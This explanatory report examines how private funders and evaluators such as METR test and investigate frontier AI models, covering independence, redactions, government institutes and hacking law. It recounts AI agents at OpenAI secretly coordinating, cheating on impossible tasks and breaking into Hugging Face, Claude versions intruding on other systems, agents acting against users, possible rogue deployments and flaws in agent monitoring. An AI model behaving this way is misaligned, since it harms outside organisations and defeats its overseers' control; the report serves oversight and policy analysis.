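# Private organisations funding and conducting sensitive AI safety interventions

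## What is a sensitive intervention on an AI system, and why would a private body carry one out?

A few companies train the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. These models write software, answer questions in chemistry and biology, and increasingly work as agents, meaning programs that plan and carry out many steps on a computer without a person prompting each one. The same abilities can help someone make a poison or find weaknesses in other people's software. Someone therefore has to test what the models can do, investigate when they misbehave and, at times, change them. Governments do some of this work, and nonprofits, firms and charitable foundations do or fund much of the rest.

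Private bodies began working on AI safety early. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI and that shifted its focus to the dangers in 2005. A few private donors kept it going. The British government did not set up its own testing institute until November 2023.

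### The terms

A *developer* is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *private evaluator* is a non-governmental body that tests or investigates a developer's models or practices. It can be a nonprofit, such as METR, or a for-profit company, such as Scale AI. A *private funder* is a foundation, pooled fund, individual or company that pays for such work. A developer that pays an outside evaluator is also a private funder.

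A *sensitive intervention* is work that tests, investigates or changes an AI system and that could harm outsiders, expose dangerous knowledge or override someone's rights if it went wrong. Testing a chatbot on school arithmetic is not one, because nobody gets hurt if the marking is wrong.

*Independence* is an evaluator's freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and publish them without the assessed party's control. An evaluator that picks its own tests but needs the developer's permission to publish the results is only partly independent. A *conflict of interest* is a tie of money, career, family or dependence that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does, so pointing one out does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. Rif Saurous of METR described a mild case to a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026. Saurous said auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the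 AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### Four kinds of intervention

Two questions sort these interventions: who has agreed to the work, and who could get hurt if it goes wrong.

| Kind | Who has agreed | Who could get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Invited work inside a developer | The developer | Mainly the developer, if secrets leak; the public, if a wrong verdict reassures it |
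| Tests of dangerous abilities, with safeguards off or in a laboratory | Usually the developer | Outsiders, through dangerous knowledge or a model that gets out of the test |
| Uninvited tests of public models | Nobody, though any user may use the model | The developer and its users; also the tester, who risks a ban or a lawsuit |
| Action that changes or disables a system its owner did not offer | Nobody, and the owner may object | The owner and everyone who relies on the system |

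Developers invite some of this work. For example, a developer that reports its model is just short of being able to do AI research on its own might ask an outside body to rerun its tests, with the same prompts and scoring, to see whether the result holds. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, calls this confirmation. It says outsiders can also try methods different from the developer's own, or provide expertise or staff that the developer is short of. METR's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where people share models, was also invited work.

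One example of a dangerous-ability test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it with the US government's testing institute, published it in October 2026 and tried it on about 30 models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. What surprised the researchers more than these scores was that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Asking questions is the mildest form of such testing. According to *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a test of whether a model would help a novice engineer a harmful pathogen can require questions from subject experts, possibly classified data on existing pathogens, and attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

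Both the knowledge gained from such a test and the model itself may leak. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* recounts OpenAI's admission that a combination of its models had breached Hugging Face and reached its production database, and a separate case in which four versions of Anthropic's Claude broke into other organisations' systems. A developer's consent to a test does not cover outsiders whose servers the model enters. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises voluntary guidance of 16 October 2026, in which three US agencies advise developers to let AI systems attack their own containment measures only where a system that escaped could not harm critical systems.

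An uninvited test can be quite ordinary. A university group might open a paid account with a chatbot, spend a month looking for phrasings that get past its safeguards without asking the company, and publish what worked. Developers commission the same kind of adversarial testing. An invitation matters less for models that anyone may download, and *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) advises evaluators to build their tests on open models first and transfer them to closed ones later.

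The last kind of intervention is the most extreme. A private group might trace a runaway agent to a stranger's server, break in and shut the agent down. Less visibly, it might plant text on the public web so that models later trained on it pick up habits their developers never chose. Even governments are only now asking for powers of this sort. In November 2026, a panel of four experts advising California's governor recommended that the state should be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). That recommendation still needs legislation.

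### Paying for the work and doing it

Often one body pays for an intervention and another carries it out. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives the example of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Coefficient Giving funded the test, Percy Liang at Stanford University created it, and others now use it to examine models before release.

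Whoever runs a test has to contain it, secure the findings, decide what is safe to publish and answer to anyone the test harms. A funder doesn't handle the model, but before it pays out any money it has to choose competent people, make sure that precautions are in place and keep its own interests from influencing the choice. It also decides, in effect, which work gets done. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that philanthropic funding in the field is concentrated in itself and its main partner, and asks other donors to correct its blind spots.

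The two sets of duties can conflict. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that when outside bodies develop tests on a grant, quality control suffers if the public authorities know too little about the work's progress. The same concern applies to a foundation. But a funder that follows the work closely enough to stop a careless test can also influence the evaluator's methods and findings. This problem is worse when the funder is the developer under test.

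### What the government institutes do, and what they lack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most established state testing body. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, and its staff measure what the models can do, test their safeguards and suggest fixes. Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute had tested over 30 models by April. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and building Inspect, an open-source testing toolkit that other national institutes and private evaluators have adopted.

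AISI has no legal right to access models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. AISI also wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the minister announced that testing of the latest models was under way, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that, when asked whether this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed" about permanence. AISI also cannot act on what it finds. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator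 and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

The American counterpart is smaller and less settled. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. It tests advanced models and their safeguards, and it helped write the October guidance on incidents, which also advises developers to work with independent outside auditors.

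In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent head. Its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the successor resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the findings, though others thought being close to the president might bring the center attention and money.

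### The case for private action

Thurnherr and colleagues argue for private involvement on grounds of speed and skill. They say public agencies tend to spend taxpayers' money cautiously and build expertise in new fields slowly, whereas a young firm can take a risk on an untried method and hire the few people who understand it. Where serious harm could come soon and no established test exists, they want whoever can build a test fastest to do so. The argument is plausible, but it rests on how bureaucracies usually behave, and AISI is a partial exception. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has drawn leading technical staff into government on lower pay than the private sector offers.

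Coefficient Giving argues that private donors can fund useful work that earns nobody a profit and that governments may take years to see the point of. Its best example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did early work on methods for keeping an AI system under control even if the system tries to defeat them. AISI and others now pursue the same research. If this account is right, private money paid for the risky first stage and a state institute followed. But the account comes from a funder that was trying to recruit other donors, so it had good reason to pick its successes.

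Another reason is independence from the developers, since a company that tests its own product has an obvious stake in the result. Developers accept that outsiders help. The Frontier Model Forum says that external assessors bring independent methods and may catch what internal teams miss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included independent evaluators in his November 2026 principles for legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. However, the Forum holds that outside assessment can complement internal processes but not replace them, and says that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely.

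It is unclear how independent such evaluators are from the companies. AP observes that the companies can restrict evaluators' access or stop using them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes further and says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, given AISI's record, but AISI also needs the developers' agreement to get access. Independence from government has some value too, because an evaluator with its own money and access can continue when a state institute stops publishing, as CAISSI did.

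### The case for leaving it to the state

The Commons committee puts legitimacy first. Although testing a model is a technical job, deciding how much danger the public should live with is political, and the committee wants ministers who answer to Parliament to make that decision. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, has made the related point that if the state cannot control the technologies a country depends on, the people it represents cannot either.

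Private philanthropy has a weak claim to speak for the public here. Campos and Schiff describe the effort to reduce extreme AI risks as elite-led, unlike mass movements such as those for the climate or animal welfare, and they report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". This philanthropy has also been close to the industry from the start. Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI developer, through Yudkowsky and became the company's first investor.

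The state's clearest advantage over private bodies is legal power. A private evaluator that finds something alarming can tell the developer and, if its contract allows, the public. A House of Commons select committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with stronger powers. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, it could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, block a release and suspend a service.

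States can also keep secrets that private bodies cannot. Thurnherr and colleagues note that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas of national security. They add that people often overestimate this obstacle, since much testing for biological risk doesn't require a security clearance.

Stein and colleagues compared nine inspection regimes in the United States and found that public bodies did more of the inspecting where outsiders could suffer badly, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and a company's claims were costly to check. In aviation, public inspectors take a large part in designing the checks and in gathering and judging the evidence. For the security of radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and the state oversees only the auditors. They conclude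 that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that look inside the model. Private evaluators could handle company governance, security and tests that see only a model's answers, under public oversight. The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure whether that division keeps people safe. Stein and colleagues also estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, which CAISSI's $10 million would hardly pay for.

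Public answerability is the hardest of the four arguments to assess at present. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that such consequential decisions should be explained in public, and that leaving developers to police themselves weakens independent checks. He also criticised the government, which he sees as moving model safety into national security, where the executive can act in secret. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary framework for testing models that it finished in August 2026.

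Few of those who favour the state want to end private evaluation. The Commons committee wants independent verification, and the California panel would make independent testing compulsory. Under the panel's proposals, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical competence. The panel also asks California to consider having state officials, instead of the AI companies, assign auditors to each evaluation.

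## What happens when a developer invites a private evaluator in?

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. They reported on 26 August, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

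The investigators also described the terms of their visit. METR has no legal power to enter a company or demand its records, so what it can learn and publish depends on what the company agrees to.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to have broad access, including being able to run the models involved and analyse training data. The agreement it reached with OpenAI the next day was much narrower. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed to answer seven questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed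 to the misbehaviour. METR concluded that it had, because many of the tasks were impossible and agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat.

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. The dates excluded two episodes that OpenAI had described in a public talk: earlier misconduct by agents in training, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

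Within those limits, OpenAI gave more access as the work went on. The original plan was for two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all, and eventually shared about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the channel the agents used to communicate. The team also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check how complete the data was, it picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this, METR estimated it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the channel in the week of the attack.

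The team could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers too, but the restriction still meant that no independent researcher could reproduce the behaviour under different conditions.

Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis. METR also thought the investigation could not have been done in the time without AI help. OpenAI decided how long the stay lasted, and a longer one would have allowed more checking by hand.

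METR took no fee, but it accepted *in-kind support* (help other than cash) in the form of free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. By the last visit, OpenAI was also letting the team use the model ten times as fast as on the first. The team needed both to analyse the larger set of transcripts in time.

### What METR could publish

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and general terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information before publication. For example, METR's private report to OpenAI had over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and METR made changes in response.

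METR opened the report by stating that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". A reader who trusts METR therefore knows that OpenAI removed no important evidence without the report noting it. But a redaction statement like this covers only what the evaluator saw. It doesn't cover evidence outside the agreed dates, or the answer to a question that METR had agreed not to ask.

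METR disclosed another influence in a footnote. Its work depends on good relationships with companies, and it did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but it stood by its substantive claims. Readers don't know which passages these concerns affected.

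Critics who discussed the report online thought these terms ruled out real independence, because OpenAI could cut the text, withdraw the free credits, and invite somebody else or nobody next time. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. This critic praised the report's investigators and blamed OpenAI, and wanted evaluators to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, with a law to compel it after severe incidents. Others replied that OpenAI had let the team come back for more data when the first batch proved inadequate.

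METR chose its methods and reached its own conclusions, but it did not control publication, so it was only partly independent. The limits on scope probably kept more useful information from the public than the redactions did. METR could at least flag a redaction, but it could not report anything about how training produced the behaviour, which other developers would most need to know to avoid a repeat.

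### Four developers at once

A few months earlier, METR had worked with OpenAI and three other developers under different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the company used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A METR tester also spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a hostile model might escape notice, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

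METR reported findings that no company would have chosen to advertise. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. It also documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Under such terms, a company can still withhold the evidence for a conclusion it cannot soften, and readers then have to take that conclusion on trust. METR published a statement that the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, and it later did the same at OpenAI.

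When an evaluator works with four developers instead of one, no single company can stop the project by pulling out. If one withholds details, the other three may still provide enough to support a conclusion about the industry. But when participation is voluntary, the public sees only the companies that stayed in. Unless the evaluator discloses refusals and withdrawals, readers can't tell whether a missing company was never asked or left after seeing its private report.

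### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026 two developers promised better terms. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff, and said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them access similar to an employee's.

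The private negotiations did not match these promises at first. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

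Both companies partly disputed this account. OpenAI said it wanted only the power to redact confidential information, not approval rights over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got used to working together.

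In mid-October Anthropic announced terms with METR that came close to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow limits, and METR may question those redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

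Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Only METR has the highest level so far, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the material on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. Testing a new partner before trusting it with secrets makes sense, but an evaluator that hopes for more access has a reason to make its first review favourable. METR is under less of this pressure than SecureBio because it has an established reputation.

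Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison leaves out the inspectors' legal authority, since a bank can't ask them to leave. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He still preferred six people to none. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would follow.

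By then, OpenAI had tried its own version. From 21 July to 11 August, partly overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation, one METR researcher and one from Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They could see internal code and documents, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and their devices stayed in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

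### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Giving an evaluator as much access as an employee does not by itself let the public check the result, as in METR's other large project at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone is prepared for them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that this work began well before the embedded-evaluator pledge and was separate from it.

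METR had access to data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. On 5 November it published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this was also very uncertain.

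Internal data led METR to a higher figure than the one Anthropic had published. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 (the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR calculated 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

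However, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Readers would particularly want to check METR's claim that it saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident of this, and the commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible obstacles.

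McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. The safety argument is serious, since METR was studying what makes AI development speed up. But the same cuts also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, and Anthropic alone decided what to redact. A third party with access to the full evidence could judge which redactions were necessary for safety.

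The terms of these five engagements differed as follows.

| Engagement in 2026 | Outsiders and time | What the developer could hold back | What the evaluators could disclose about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four developers | METR; assessment window of one month | Non-public evidence it did not approve | Whether important information was missing |
| Monitoring test, OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Sensitive information; the full report stayed private | They could not independently disclose redactions |
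| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | Three people, six days | Any non-public information except scope and terms | Whether important information was missing |
| Speed of AI development, Anthropic | METR staff, eleven weeks | Any non-public information | That most of the key evidence was missing |
| Embedded evaluation, Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Narrowly defined categories | The nature of a redaction, and whether they agree with it |

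### Who can end the relationship

A developer that dislikes a report can leave the evaluator out of its next assessment, supply less data, or stop the free credits, all without breaking a contract or dismissing anyone. The evaluator can also leave and say so publicly, but it has more to lose. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so METR cannot easily replace one, while a developer that loses METR can turn to another evaluator or do without.

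This dependence can affect a report at every stage. The developer first decides whether to admit any evaluators, and which ones. It can then refuse a question, as when METR and OpenAI agreed to leave training out. An evaluator that insists on the question may lose the whole investigation, so it has reason to accept a narrower investigation and publish what it can.

Once work begins, the evaluator sees only what the developer supplies. OpenAI first gave METR less than a quarter of the transcripts METR eventually received, and supplied the rest after METR complained. If OpenAI had refused, METR could only have published a weaker analysis with a warning attached.

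When writing its report, the evaluator has to decide which redactions to dispute and how bluntly to word its criticism. If it expects to need the company again, it may choose the milder of two accurate sentences. It can do this without being asked, so METR's footnote about its drafting is more informative than any contract clause.

Confidentiality rules also limit what an evaluator can say outside its reports. METR asks its staff to comment on developers only from public information and, except in official communications, to avoid sweeping statements about them. It also warns staff against confirming that they *lack* access to something, because that reveals information too. These precautions protect secrets that developers would not otherwise share, but they also mean that outsiders can't conclude much from METR's silence about a company. METR may have found nothing, may never have looked,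 or may not be free to talk.

Several things limit the danger. METR works with a number of developers, so losing one would hurt but not end its work. It depends on donations and does not accept payment from AI companies, so a developer can't cut its salaries. Developers also want the credit that comes with outside review, and dropping a respected evaluator straight after a harsh report would look bad. One security measure under discussion would weaken the first protection by barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Each team would then depend on a single company for its access.

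Anthropic's treatment of METR is some evidence that criticism need not end a relationship. In a review of 8 May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised the rigour of the argument, the weight Anthropic had put on a staff survey, and the survey's sample size and framing. Anthropic then gave METR wider access in August and again in October. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. This is one company's behaviour over about a year, while it was publicly campaigning for outside evaluators. A company less interested in appearing open might react differently.

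### Whether the work mainly serves developers

Critics also charge that outside evaluations mainly benefit the companies that invite them. A developer gets expert criticism and can announce that independent researchers have examined its systems, while the public gets a shorter document that the developer could cut. The test of OpenAI's monitoring is the best example. OpenAI received 61 pages and a chance to fix its weaknesses, and readers received a summary and OpenAI's assurance that it had fixed them. Since METR takes no fees, its donors were in effect helping to pay for security improvements at one of the world's richest start-ups.

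A developer can also gain more credibility than the actual scrutiny justifies. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR tried to correct an exaggerated idea of its role, explaining that it had piloted some informal tests with companies but had no formal arrangements committing them to give it access. Anthropic's October terms go considerably further, but someone who hears that "METR works with OpenAI" could still assume far more oversight than two people in the building for three weeks.

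One reply is that the public benefits when a developer fixes a weakness, even if nobody outside reads the details. An agent that escapes monitoring at OpenAI can harm other people's systems, as happened to Hugging Face. Publishing a full description of the weakness before it is fixed would help attackers. This justifies keeping technical details private for a time, but not preventing evaluators from disclosing that redactions exist. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

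METR has also published findings that developers had no obvious wish to make public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could make this comparison only because it had access to the private version. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

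The headline finding that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast is weaker evidence of METR's independence, because Anthropic was preparing to go public later that month and some investors may welcome rapid progress. METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report understated the speed is harder to see as a favour.

On balance, the charge is convincing when only the developer receives the full findings, and much less convincing when the evaluator publishes its own conclusions and can dispute redactions. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts. METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication and had no mandate to verify it, but METR's report let readers compare that account with an outsider's reading of the agents' transcripts.

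### The evaluator's own security

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access because an evaluator can fail to protect their secrets. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, restricts details to the researchers involved, and tests and audits its security at least once a year. Even so, attackers targeted it twice in 2026. METR (2026) disclosed both incidents in August and called them near-misses.

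In March a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that was reachable from the internet. The researcher had built the app on it with an AI coding tool, and a flaw in the app switched off its login check. An attacker got in and stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, the attacker used the key for three weeks, consuming credits with a commercial value of about $600,000. A developer had supplied the credits free, so METR did not lose the money. METR found no evidence that the attacker had reached sensitive information.

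METR was slow to notice the theft partly because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of model time, so the stolen usage looked ordinary. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* adds that the credits were free, so there was no bill to alert METR, and METR could not then set a spending limit on the keys. In-kind support from developers can weaken an evaluator's financial controls as well as its independence.

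The May incident came closer to the material developers worry about. METR received a warning that attackers, apparently after money, might be seeking access to advanced models. The attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up credentials. At the time, METR was accidentally exposing a database through a public website. A bug there could have let someone read unpublished test data, and the database also held sensitive model data that METR had loaded by mistake. The attackers probed the site but did not appear to find the bug. An independent researcher found and reported it, and METR took the interface offline and paid a reward.

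METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and set up monitoring for unusual use of its keys. It also said an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, the kind of accident that had happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

These incidents strengthen the developers' case for keeping evaluators on company premises and equipment. OpenAI did so during the monitoring test, and Anthropic issued laptops to METR's six embedded staff. If METR had kept Anthropic's most sensitive data on its own systems in May, the exposed database might have done real damage. But an evaluator working on a company's laptop and network writes its notes on equipment that the company controls and could inspect. The privacy of those notes, and of employees who talk to the evaluators, then depends on the developer's restraint. In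 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff.

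## What may a private tester lawfully do, and who answers when a test harms an outsider?

METR worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic by invitation, which settles most legal questions between an evaluator and a developer. But the developer's permission doesn't bind outsiders, and possessing some material is a crime even if the developer allows it. Most of the relevant law is older than the models, so lawyers have to guess how courts will apply it to AI testing.

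### Getting into other people's computers

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a company that switches off a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks could also face a charge under the Act's recklessness provision, and victims may be able to sue for damages. Under that provision, a prosecutor must still prove that somebody accessed a computer intentionally, but can prove recklessness instead of intent to cause damage.

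A tester who downloads an open model and runs it on their own machines faces little risk under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and needs no permission beyond the model's licence. Tests on a developer's servers are harder to classify. A paying user may send the model questions, but it is unsettled whether that permission still holds when the user words a question to get past the safeguards. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the US Justice Department gives weight to technical barriers, as well as contractual limits, when it decides whether someone exceeded their authorisation. A prosecutor could argue that a model's safety filter is a technical barrier, though a defence lawyer could reply that the user never entered any part of the system that was closed to them.

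In May 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. A researcher who tricks a chatbot into revealing other users' data probably fits that definition, but one who checks whether it gives women worse financial advice probably doesn't, because unfair advice isn't a security flaw. Krebs On Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reported legal experts' warnings that even researchers who fit the definition can't use the policy as a defence in court, and that it doesn't stop private lawsuits. The department can also change the policy without a new law.

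Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to seek access to a computer while knowing one has no permission. Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research. The knowledge requirement does protect some careless testers, since someone who believes a model is attacking a sealed simulation doesn't know it is attacking a real company. Even the offence that covers reckless damage requires the offender to know the act is unauthorised.

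In both countries, then, a private tester needs permission from the owner of any computer that isn't their own. A developer can give that permission for its own systems, but neither it nor a foundation paying for the test can give it for anyone else's.

### Breaking a developer's terms

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which is what an uninvited tester wants to try. Under the Justice Department's policy, breaking the terms of a service open to the public isn't enough on its own for a criminal charge. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but it is more likely to close the account, which it can do without going to court. That may end the research of someone who studies that developer's models.

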